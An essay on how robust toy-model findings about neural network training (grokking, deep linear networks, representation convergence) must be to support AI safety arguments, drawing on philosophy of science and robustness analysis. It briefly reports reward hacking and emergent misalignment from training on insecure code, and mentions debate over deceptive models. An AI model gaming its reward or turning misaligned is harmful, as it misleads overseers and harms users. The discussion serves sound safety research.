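# How robust toy-model findings about neural network training must be before they support AI safety arguments

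## What a toy model of neural network training is

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function gives the desired outputs on a set of examples. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are neural networks with billions of weights. Nobody can follow that many numbers one at a time, so researchers who study how networks learn often use something much smaller, such as a network with a few neurons, an artificial task like clock arithmetic, or a set of equations they can solve on paper. A deliberately small or idealised system like this is called a toy model, and the large network they want to draw conclusions about is called the target system. People have used some toy-model findings in arguments about whether advanced AI will be safe, sometimes as grounds for alarm and sometimes as grounds for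 reassurance. Whether the findings can support those arguments depends partly on what kind of thing a toy model is, and there are some terms for describing this in both machine learning and the philosophy of science.

### A network with two weights

Take a network with one input x, one neuron and one output:

f(x) = a · φ(w · x)

The numbers w and a are the weights. The symbol φ stands for the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function that the neuron applies to its input. Two common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1, and ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

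Suppose the network should output 1 when x is 1. The loss measures how wrong the network is. Here it is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − 1)². Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing its slope with respect to each weight and moving each weight a small step downhill. With ReLU and both weights starting at 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the loss is 0.281. Both slopes are −0.375, so a step at a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 raises each weight to 0.5375, and the loss falls to 0.253. Training repeats such steps thousands or millions of times.

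If w starts at −0.5 instead, ReLU turns the neuron's input into zero, so the output and both slopes are zero and training never changes the weights. With tanh and the same starting weights, both slopes are nonzero and the weights start to change immediately. Even in a network this small, a claim about how the network learns can be true only because the network uses ReLU.

The starting weights are normally random. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematical theory, describes the usual method as drawing them from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of that curve is the initialization scale. A seed is the number that fixes the random draws, so a researcher can reuse it to repeat a run exactly or change it to see how much of the result was luck. Scale can matter as much as the choice of activation function. Simon and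 colleagues reproduce an experiment in which 200 ReLU neurons learn to imitate a network of three neurons. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew a good deal and lined up with the three neurons, which theorists call rich learning. With the output multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved although the loss still fell, which they call lazy learning. Changing the size of the starting weights can similarly push a network from one regime to the other.

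Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used settings under which a weight loses a thousandth of its size per step unless the gradient counteracts the shrinkage. A network generalizes when it also does well on examples it did not see in training. To measure this, researchers hold some examples back as a test set and report accuracy on the training and test sets separately. Training dynamics are the changes in the network's weights, internal representations and behaviour from the first step to the last.

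### Regularities and mechanistic stories

Claims about training dynamics come in two strengths, and the weaker kind describes an observed regularity. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network inside language models) with about 400,000 weights on division modulo 97 (division on a clock with 97 hours). The network saw half of the possible problems during training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while test accuracy took nearly a million steps to get there and improved very little before step 100,000. The team named this late jump grokking. Anyone can check for it by plotting training and test accuracy, without explaining what happens inside the network.

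Nanda and colleagues identified the internal parts and changes that produce the curves. They trained a one-layer ReLU transformer to add modulo 113 and then analyzed its weights. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does this at five different frequencies, and the resulting waves reinforce one another only at the correct answer. Deleting those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. The researchers then traced this circuit (a part of the network that carries out one computation) back through training. It grew throughout the flat stretch of the test curve, but test accuracy jumped only after weight decay had removed the memorized answers.

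On this account, accuracy jumps late because a general circuit takes over from memorization. The accuracy curve alone is not enough evidence for that explanation. Networks that do modular addition equally well may use different algorithms internally. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts earlier work that found two, the "Clock" and the "Pizza". *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traces the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports the same late jump in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical methods that have no neurons to form a circuit.

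Miller and colleagues' finding does not undermine the explanation of Nanda's own network, because the deletions are direct evidence about that network. But it does mean that a late jump elsewhere is not enough to show that a hidden circuit was growing there. Researchers also usually derive their measures of a circuit's growth from the finished mechanism and apply them backwards to earlier stages of training, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. To get advance warning of a new ability, someone would need to know the mechanism before it had finished forming.

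*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further in its interpretation, describing the change in Nanda's network as a shift from rote memorization to "principled understanding". The accuracy curves and the deletions don't establish whether "understanding" is the right word.

### Toy models in the philosophy of science

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) describes toy models as strongly idealised models that include only a few of the causes at work and refer to some phenomenon in the world. The idealisation may leave something out, as a model of a pendulum leaves out its colour, or distort something, as when a physicist assumes infinitely many molecules. Models vary by degree in simplicity and idealisation, so there is no sharp line between toy models and others.

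Their main distinction is between embedded and autonomous toy models. An embedded toy model belongs to a well-confirmed general theory. Their example is a Newtonian model of the Sun and a single planet. The model ignores every other body in the solar system, but one can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and work out how the orbit changes. An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid separates into blocks. No established theory of cities predicts what would happen if one added incomes, rents or housing law.

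This difference affects what kind of explanation a model can give. A how-actually explanation cites the factors that produced the phenomenon. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that an embedded toy model can give one, provided the theory justifies its idealisations and its explanatory assumptions are at least approximately true. Some autonomous toy models, including Schelling's, give only a how-possibly explanation, which cites factors that could have produced the phenomenon. Chicago's residents may well have the mild preference in Schelling's model, and that preference may well give the city a tendency to segregate, but the segregation Chicago actually has could have come from something else.

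The claim covers only some autonomous models, and others may do better. How-possibly explanations are also useful as counterexamples. Schelling's grid is a counterexample to the view that segregation must come from strong prejudice, and Nanda's network is one to the view that a flat test curve means nothing is changing inside the network. But Nanda's network does not establish that a circuit is growing during a flat stretch in a language model's training.

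Deep learning has no theory that guides the return from the simple case to the full one, as Newtonian mechanics does in the planetary example. Of the toy models that keep the nonlinearity of real networks, Simon and colleagues write that each captures a slice of the dynamics and that "no unified framework has emerged". One could still argue that all toy models of deep learning are embedded, because researchers know the rule of training exactly. Simon and colleagues emphasize that nothing about the process is hidden and that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient, but this knowledge has not provided a guide comparable to Newtonian mechanics.

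A closer parallel is the MIT bag model, which Reutlinger and colleagues mention and then set aside. It treats a particle such as the proton as a hard sphere in which quarks move freely. Physicists have the underlying theory, quantum chromodynamics, but at low energies they can solve it only with heavy computer simulation. The bag model is not a model of that theory in the strict sense, and its justification is a story connecting the two. Many toy models of training seem to be in the same position. The exact equations exist, but nobody can solve them for the target system, and a story connects them to the toy model. Lazy networks come closest to being an exception, since their theory becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide. But their internal representations hardly change during training, and how representations change is much of what researchers want to know about large models.

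Some toy models may not represent anything. *Talk about toy models* (2017), by the philosopher Joshua Luczak, defends this view with the Kac ring, a circle of black and white balls that all move one place at each step and change colour when they pass marked points. Physicists use it to understand how a system with reversible rules can still appear to settle permanently, and it serves this purpose without representing any gas. Luczak and Zuchowski (2020) make the same claim about two models that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest used to clarify why entropy increases. *Toys as tools for good science* (Luczak, 2023) connects whether a model represents something to the intentions of the person using it. On this view, one researcher could use a tiny network to clarify a concept and another could use it as a stand-in for a language model, but only the second would need to defend the resemblance.

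### Solvable equations and small trained networks

In machine learning, "toy model" can mean two different things. One is a mathematical idealisation simple enough to solve. The best known is the deep linear network, a neural network with every activation function removed. Because its layers multiply together, it can compute nothing that a single layer could not, but the same multiplication makes its learning nonlinear.

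The two-weight network shows how. Without φ it becomes f(x) = a · w · x. Let the correct answer be s times x, with the inputs scaled so that x² averages 1, let both weights start equal and positive, and write u for the product a · w. When the steps are very small, gradient descent turns into the equation

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and its solution, from a starting value u₀, is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) · e^(−2st))

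This is an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises steeply, then levels off at s. The product reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). For s = 1, that is about 2.3 if u₀ is 0.01 and about 4.6 if u₀ is 0.0001, so the same rise comes later when the starting weights are smaller. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out the general case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). If the starting weights line up with the structure of the task, a large linear network splits into many independent copies of this equation and learns the strongest patterns in the data first. They also compared their solution with a small tanh network, but cautioned that the match probably depends on the problem.

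People also use "toy model" for a small trained network, like Nanda's transformer or the networks that learn group operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Reutlinger and colleagues restrict their account to mathematical models and leave out material ones such as laboratory organisms, so their categories fit small trained networks only by extension. A small trained network is itself a neural network, and researchers can experiment on it.

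In *Why Experiments Matter*, Currie and Levy distinguish the object of an experiment, which the scientist manipulates, from its target, which the scientist wants to understand. An experiment can confirm a hypothesis especially well when the scientist controls the object and the object is a specimen, meaning a typical instance of the target in the respects that the hypothesis concerns. When Newton passed sunlight through prisms, the beam from his window was a specimen of sunlight. A model, by contrast, represents its target, and any inference from the model to the target needs an argument that the representation is accurate.

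The same object can be a specimen for one hypothesis and a model for another. Richard Lenski's laboratory has bred lines of the bacterium *E. coli* for decades. The bacteria are specimens when the hypothesis is about *E. coli*, and the work is then an experiment. Currie and Levy allow that the same bacteria can also serve as a model for a hypothesis about large-scale evolution over geological time, but they consider that inference less firm.

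Nanda's transformer fits the pattern well. Experimenters have nearly total control over it, and the late jump appeared with five different seeds, other prime numbers and other architectures. The work is an experiment on specimens when used as evidence about small transformers that learn modular addition under weight decay, but a model when used as evidence about a large language model.

Toy networks rarely qualify as specimens of a broader kind, such as transformers trained by gradient descent, that also includes large models. Currie and Levy accept that an object can be a specimen of several nested kinds, as a piece of copper is also a piece of metal, but they require a way of picking the object that does not favour unusual cases. Researchers pick toy networks because they show an effect clearly. Power and colleagues found that the long delay was typical when the training set was close to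 the smallest from which the network could generalize at all. With more data, the training and test curves tended to move together. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalization, a standard component of language models, and trained on the same 3,800 or so examples 40,000 times, far more repetition than language models get.

The small network may still be typical in the respect that matters for a given hypothesis. Currie and Levy treat typicality as something scientists can investigate, as biologists do when they compare mutant strains with wild types. A machine learning researcher can investigate it by repeating a measurement in a larger network. Until someone has done that for the property in question, anyone who generalizes from the small network to the large one needs a separate argument that the two are alike in that respect.

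## The steps from a small-network result to a safety conclusion

A safety argument reasons from evidence to a conclusion about whether an AI system is dangerous or acceptably safe. When the evidence comes from a toy network and the conclusion concerns a large language model, the argument depends on five premises:

1. Reliability. The effect occurs reliably in the toy setting.
2. Measurement. The quantity that researchers measured is what they say it is.
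3. Mechanism. The proposed mechanism causes the effect.
4. Transfer. The conditions that the mechanism needs also hold in the target system, and nothing there overrides it.
5. Relevance. The effect matters to the safety conclusion.

In Nanda's modular addition network, a general circuit grew while test accuracy stayed flat. Someone might conclude from this that a dangerous ability could be forming inside a language model even while the model keeps failing a test for it.

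### What would break each premise

The reliability premise fails if the effect depends on luck or on a narrow choice of settings. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. A researcher who trains one network of each size could see either smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. Nanda's late jump appeared with all five seeds, so it is reliable in that setup.

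The measurement premise fails if the measured number reflects the measurement procedure more than the network. Nanda and colleagues tracked their circuit with two quantities. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies of the finished circuit. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when it can use everything except those five. Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss began to rise after about 1,400 passes through the training data, about 8,000 passes before the test loss dropped. Because both quantities depend on the finished circuit's frequencies, neither would have revealed an earlier circuit that used other frequencies and later disappeared.

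To show that a mechanism causes an effect, researchers have to change something, and what they can conclude depends on what they change. Deleting a component from a finished network shows that the network needs it at that point but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, not that the ability developed because the component formed. Changing the training process gives better evidence of that. Nanda and colleagues found that the late jump did not occur without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a rule that discourages overly complex solutions). When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the jump occurred with all three seeds at two of the dropout rates. When they used a penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead, it never occurred. Some kinds of regularization therefore seem to be part of the cause, but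 weight decay is not the only one that works.

Transfer can fail because the target system lacks a condition that the toy network had. The late jump in test performance, for example, needs scarce data. When a small transformer learned to add five-digit numbers from new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. When it was limited to 700 examples, the gap between the two came back. Language models rarely train on such scarce data, so they may not show a long delay. The target may also contain something that overrides the mechanism. A large model has many more circuits than a toy network, and a half-formed ability might show up early through one of them.

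Finally, a result can be true of the target system and still make no difference to the conclusion. One such result might be that a model's ordinary test score can stay flat while a circuit grows. This would not much change the assessment of developers who check for a dangerous ability by training the model further to bring it out, because they don't rely on that score.

### Multiplying the premises

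Suppose someone gives the reliability premise a probability of 0.95. If it is true, they give the measurement premise 0.8. If both are true, they give the mechanism premise 0.6, and if all three are true, they give the transfer premise 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they are not unusually pessimistic. The probability that all four premises hold is

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.18

Three of the four premises are more likely true than false, yet the whole chain probably fails, and any doubt about relevance lowers the probability further. The calculation can also help researchers decide what to study next. Running hundreds more seeds could raise reliability from 0.95 to at most 1, which would bring the product to 0.19. An experiment on the target system that raised transfer from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the product.

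Multiplying like this is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks people often get this wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a probability of 50%, which implies an overall chance of under 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same numbers implied 25%, but prediction markets put his chances at about 75%. A candidate who has got through four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to get through the fifth. Similarly, a mechanism that has survived hard tests in a toy network is more likely to hold in a large model than an untested one. Splitting an argument into more steps can also make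 almost any argument look weak, since ten steps at 80% each give 11%.

A more basic problem is that 0.18 is the probability that this argument works, and its conclusion may be true for other reasons. If the relevance premise is certain and the conclusion has a 50% chance of being true even when the chain fails, the conclusion's total probability is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59. Someone who rejects a toy-model argument should return to what they believed without it, which need not be the opposite of its conclusion. Adding up the probabilities of different routes to a conclusion is also a mistake. Six routes at 0.18 each would add up to more than 1, and routes that rely on the same measurement will fail together if it is bad.

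Researchers can sometimes skip most of these steps by observing the effect in the target system. They no longer need the toy network, but they still have to show that their measurement is sound and that the effect matters.

### The warning about abrupt change

Some researchers see sudden changes during training as a safety concern. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 language models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Every model with more than one layer gained most of its in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, in a short period early in training. Olsson and colleagues write that abrupt changes in general are a concern because "undesired or dangerous behavior could emerge abruptly". Nanda and colleagues also write that the emergence of new abilities "poses risks". Both teams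 cite reward hacking as an example, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which making a model just 30% larger could cause it.

The small networks changed suddenly within a single training run, whereas the 30% figure comes from comparing finished models of different sizes. Evidence of sudden change in one case is not necessarily evidence of it in the other. When Zhao and colleagues compared addition networks of increasing size, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually, apart from a real jump between two and three layers. A developer who trains only one model of each size could easily mistake a gradual change in the odds of success for a threshold.

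There is now evidence from language models themselves that abilities can appear suddenly within a training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of public language models, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next, at a point in training that varied with the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all twenty models at the two largest sizes did.

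The researchers also looked for the cause. They copied attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model draws on, from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. Copying the patterns of 16 components, chosen for their effect on this answer, recovered most of the missing performance. The experiment therefore shows that the patterns were enough to produce the answer, but not why they formed when they did.

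The warning doesn't need that explanation, because if skills appear suddenly in language models, they do so whether or not anyone can correctly explain why. It depends mainly on the transfer premise, and it is hard to show that dangerous abilities in much larger systems will appear suddenly because skills like copying a sequence do. Copying a sequence takes two components that are of little use without each other, so it makes sense that the skill appears all at once. A dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, probably draws on many skills. Nanda's five-digit addition network learned each of the six digits of the answer in its own sudden step, but the average loss curve shows these steps only as small bumps, and one isn't visible at all. An ability with hundreds of parts might therefore improve quite smoothly.

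Olsson and colleagues recommend caution about extrapolating to models many orders of magnitude larger. They trained each model only once, and they saved snapshots of their full-scale models only each time the number of training steps doubled. The change took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, which is a single doubling, so they have only about one snapshot of each full-scale model from that period.

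The strength of the warning also depends on its wording. Olsson and colleagues say that dangerous behaviour *could* emerge abruptly, and the observed cases are good evidence that this is possible. The claim that dangerous abilities *will* arrive without warning is stronger, and Nanda's results count somewhat against it, because restricted loss fell well before test loss did. But the team's measures work only for small networks on one task, and the researchers say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come. A sudden change in the middle of training also matters more if developers are already using unfinished versions of the model than if they test the finished model thoroughly before anyone uses it.

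### The reassurance from regularity

Other people cite results about training as reasons to worry less about AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Critics replying on forums object that deep learning is much more "regular" than this. They argue that the architecture and training data largely determine the outcome, and that researchers can study how before the stakes become high. They cite two experiments in particular.

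In the first, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained several image classifiers ten times each from different starting weights. They then drew a straight line between the weights of two trained networks and bent it away from regions of high loss. They found paths along which the loss hardly rose. The forum argument treats this as evidence that different runs do not end up in separate valleys with very different behaviour. But the researchers measured loss, and two networks with the same loss can make different mistakes. In their more modern architectures, any two networks shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images, which the researchers give as proof that the networks are distinct.

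In the second, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, compared internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its inputs. These lists differ from run to run, but the angles between them change very little when the data and the design stay the same. The team therefore described each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference inputs, which let them connect parts of separately trained networks without further training. They also tried this on two sets of English word representations trained on different data. Describing words this way raised the average similarity between the two versions of a word from 0.01 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But the two sets still differed, since the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in each was only 0.34 to 0.39.

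A broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that all networks converge on one representation of the world as they grow. This has run into a measurement problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores are higher for wider networks even when the representations are unrelated. Suppose two networks convert each of n inputs into lists of d₁ and d₂ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The total squared covariance between the two sets of lists should ideally be zero, but its expected value is

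d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

With 1,001 inputs, this is 10 for lists of 100 numbers and 1,000 for lists of 1,000 numbers. Scores that count shared nearest neighbours don't have this problem, because for n inputs, two unrelated networks share on average k/(n − 1) of each input's k nearest neighbours, however wide the networks are.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the inputs of one network and counting only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry between vision and language models disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near one another remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two types of score also differ in what they compare, so the contrast is hard to interpret. These findings weaken the broader version of the regularity argument, but they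 do not overturn Moschella's results, which mostly concern networks with similar tasks and data.

Evidence from language models is more favourable, at least for larger ones. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of small language models trained from four seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how closely Pythia models agreed in their next-word predictions. Agreement between larger models increased late in training, while the smallest models agreed about as much at the end as at the start. Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of two Qwen language models and retrained each 80 times on the same data. The half-billion-parameter model learned the format of a multiple-choice test in only some runs, but the 1.5-billion-parameter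 model learned it consistently.

If larger models are more regular, the transfer premise has more support here than in most toy-model arguments. However, Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models' predictions for rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start, and unusual inputs are a natural place to look for safety failures. Changing the data can also break an apparent regularity. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated things. Earlier work had found that different bad datasets produce nearly the same internal direction (a pattern of activity that accompanies the harmful answers). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a test of this on a 32-billion-parameter model. Removing the direction found with insecure code from a copy trained on bad medical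 advice made that copy *more* misaligned, although removing the copy's own direction made it less so.

When people use the regularity argument for reassurance, it depends mainly on the relevance premise, because training can be regular and reliably produce something bad. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, changing the learning schedule made little difference to how misaligned it became. Regularity is a reasonable answer to the claim that training the same system twice would give very different results, but to conclude that a system will be safe, one also has to show that its developers know which data will produce the behaviour they want. The people who replied on the forum don't claim this. They accept that future systems may be dangerous if developers reward the wrong things, and they object to one explanation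 of the danger. There is a further dispute about whether training prefers simple solutions and whether a deceptive model could be one of them.

### Why safety engineering might need theory

Jesse Hoogland, who researches the mathematics of learning, also relies on regularity in the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Hoogland says that different architectures often learn very similar representations from the same data, and concludes that developers control what a model becomes mainly through data. But two models can behave identically in training and differently once people use them, and they can reach the same loss in different ways. Testing before release may not reveal these differences, so Hoogland thinks developers need a theory of how data shapes a model's internal structure and how that structure shapes behaviour.

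The talk compares AI with the steam engine, which engineers improved for decades by trial and error. After a boiler explosion on a steam packet killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a committee of the British Parliament recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before there was a theory that explained heat and pressure. Hoogland thinks AI is at a similar stage, compares guardrails to safety valves and tests for dangerous abilities to pressure tests, and says that "Evals alone aren't going to be enough in the limit".

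The comparison supports practical measures at least as much as theory, because engineers could fit safety valves without knowing any thermodynamics. The transfer premise is a better reason to want theory. Pressure tests are informative about boilers like the ones tested, but engineers can use a theory to predict what will happen at pressures nobody has tried. Toy-model arguments about future AI systems need theory for the same reason, since nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist yet.

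Singular learning theory, the theory Hoogland favours, does make predictions of this kind. It assigns each region of possible weights a score called the free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ measures how complex its solutions are. The learner favours the region with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 5, and a complex one has L = 0.10 and λ = 20. The simple solution wins until there are about 14,400 examples, and then the preference switches abruptly to the complex one. If this held for real networks, it would explain why some abilities appear suddenly and how the timing depends on the data.

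However, the theory describes an idealised learner that assigns probabilities to all possible settings of the weights, whereas real networks start from one setting and change it step by step. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and proposes to test the theory's predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. The idealised learner is therefore a toy model too, and anyone who bases a safety argument on it has to defend the same premise about transfer.

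## What agreement among simplified models can show

Researchers who cannot solve the equations for a complicated system often build several simplified models of it and look for results that all of them share. Robustness analysis means changing the assumptions or methods behind a result and checking whether it still holds. Researchers need it most in fields like population biology and deep learning, where no established theory shows how much each simplification distorts the answer. The philosophical debate about robustness analysis developed around biology and economics, but most of its arguments also apply to toy models of training.

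### Levins's independent lies

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) argued that a faithful model of a community of species would require perhaps 100 simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists couldn't solve the equations, and they couldn't interpret a solution if they had one. They therefore have to simplify, and afterwards they can't easily tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications.

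Levins's remedy is to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models all lead to the same result, Levins calls it a robust theorem and writes that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, a model with two separate habitats and another with a continuous range of conditions both predict that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Both models leave out genetics and determine only which population would do best, but a third model that includes one gene with two variants gives the same result.

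Levins also gives an example of agreement that is misleading. The logistic equation describes a population of size x that can grow at a rate r until it reaches K, the largest number the environment can support:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

This model implies that populations with a higher r are smaller on average. A colleague had derived the same result from equations for many predators and prey, which have no K in them. The two models are rather different, but they agree because they share a questionable feature. In both, a high r makes a population recover faster when it is small but also crash faster when it is too large, and nobody had meant r to have the second effect. The result can also reverse if something else kills a fixed share p of the population. For a constant K, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.2, that is 600 when r is 0.5 and 800 when r is 1, so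 the population with the higher r is larger.

The philosopher William Wimsatt later described the common aim of all such methods as "the distinguishing of the real from the illusory" (quoted in Weisberg 2005, *Robustness Analysis*). An illusory result here is an artefact, produced by the method of study rather than by the thing studied.

### When every model is false

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, object that this amounts to confirming a claim without looking at any data. Suppose that every model in a set implies some result R. As Weisberg summarises their argument, there are three possibilities:

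- The biologist knows that all the models are false. Their agreement is then no evidence for R, because false assumptions can imply false conclusions.
- The biologist knows that at least one model is true, though perhaps not which one. R must then be true.
- The biologist does not know whether any of the models is true. Their agreement again gives no assurance that R is true.

The third case may be a matter of degree. Someone who is 30% sure that the set contains a true model should be at least 30% sure of anything that all the models imply. This does not help with idealised models, because everyone knows that they are false. Toy models of training belong to the first case, because nobody believes that a one-layer network trained on modular addition is a true description of a language model.

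Levins replied in 1993 that robustness analysis was never supposed to replace observation. Biologists rely on observation to choose the core model and its plausible variations, and again to test the predictions that follow. In a passage that Weisberg quotes, Levins describes the purpose as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing, and still understand the system".

Bycroft (2010) thinks, in *Going Outside the Model*, that this reply and Weisberg's own both miss the more serious part of the criticism, which is about how to ensure that the models are independent. Levins's population example supports this, because the two derivations shared a flaw that no one could have found by counting them.

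### A pesticide that helps the pest

Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models, but thinks that models with a common causal structure can do better. The main illustration is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently for a population of prey, V, and a population of predators, P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

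Here r is the rate at which the prey would multiply without predators, and m is the rate at which the predators would die without prey. The number a measures how efficiently predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn captured prey into new predators. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average sizes of the two populations over time, which are r/a for the predators and m/(ab) for the prey. The ratio of predators to prey is therefore

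ρ = rb/m

With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are 500 prey and 100 predators on average, and ρ is 0.2. Suppose a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both species, which lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The averages change to 700 prey and 80 predators, and ρ falls to 0.11. If the prey are the pest, the farmer has made the problem worse. The average number of prey is the number that just sustains the predators, so when predators die faster, it takes more prey to sustain them. When prey multiply more slowly, fewer predators are enough to hold them in check. Biologists call this the Volterra principle.

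The first of Weisberg's four steps is to look for a result that a varied group of models shares. In the original equations both populations rise and fall forever, and the size of the swings depends only on the starting numbers. Real prey also compete with one another for food, so one can add a limit K to their growth, which makes it density-dependent:

dV/dt = r(1 − V/K)V − aVP

The ratio becomes

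ρ = r(abK − m)/(aKm)

With K = 2,000 and the other numbers as before, the oscillations die away and the populations settle at 500 prey and 75 predators. With the pesticide, they settle at 700 and 52, and ρ falls from 0.15 to 0.074. The oscillations continued forever in the earlier model only because it left out competition among the prey. The Volterra principle holds with or without that competition, and also in a more complicated model that limits how much each predator can eat.

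The second step is to find what the models have in common that produces the result. In this case it is that the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The third step interprets the mathematics as a claim about living populations. This yields a robust theorem, which has the general form:

*Other things equal, if [common structure] is present, then [robust property] will follow.*

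The fourth step tests the theorem's stability by looking for conditions that break the connection. In the first pair of equations, for example, a spray that harmed only the prey would lower r and leave m unchanged. The prey would still average 500, while the predators would fall to 80. The theorem therefore needs to specify a pesticide that kills both species. In principle, enough such tests could replace the vague phrase "other things equal" with a list of exceptions.

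### From the theorem to a real population

A robust theorem is a conditional statement. It can be true even if no population has the common structure, so on its own it gives no information about any particular orchard. Suppose the insects in one orchard run out of leaves long before predators affect their numbers. The predators' death rate does not control the number of insects there, and the theorem gives no reason to expect more insects after spraying. This case does not contradict the theorem, because the orchard does not meet its condition.

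Weisberg says that anyone applying the theorem has to show that the common structure is present in the system and that no other cause overrides it. The transfer premise of a safety argument asserts both of these things about a large model. A hundred toy networks that share a mechanism and an effect may strongly support the claim that the mechanism produces the effect if no other cause overrides it, but still provide no evidence that the mechanism operates in a language model.

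Trusting the theorem also requires some reason to believe that the mathematics can represent living things at all. Weisberg calls this low-level confirmation and thinks that it comes from the past success of the whole framework rather than from robustness analysis, which identifies the theorem. Biologists have made enough correct predictions with coupled differential equations to trust that the equations' consequences will hold in any population the equations describe.

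This part is easier for small trained networks than in biology, because the networks actually follow the training rule. Solvable equations need some checking. For example, the derivation of the S-shaped learning curve for the two-weight linear network assumes infinitely small training steps, but real training uses finite ones.

### Three kinds of robustness

In 2006 the philosopher James Woodward distinguished several meanings of "robust". A conclusion has inferential robustness if it follows from the same data under different assumptions about how to analyse them. The apparent convergence of vision and language models in overall geometry lacked this robustness, since most of the convergence disappeared under Gröger and colleagues' correction. A result has derivational robustness if it follows from several models with different simplifications, as the Volterra principle does. A result has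 measurement robustness if different procedures for measuring the same quantity agree, as when a mercury thermometer and an infrared sensor show the same temperature.

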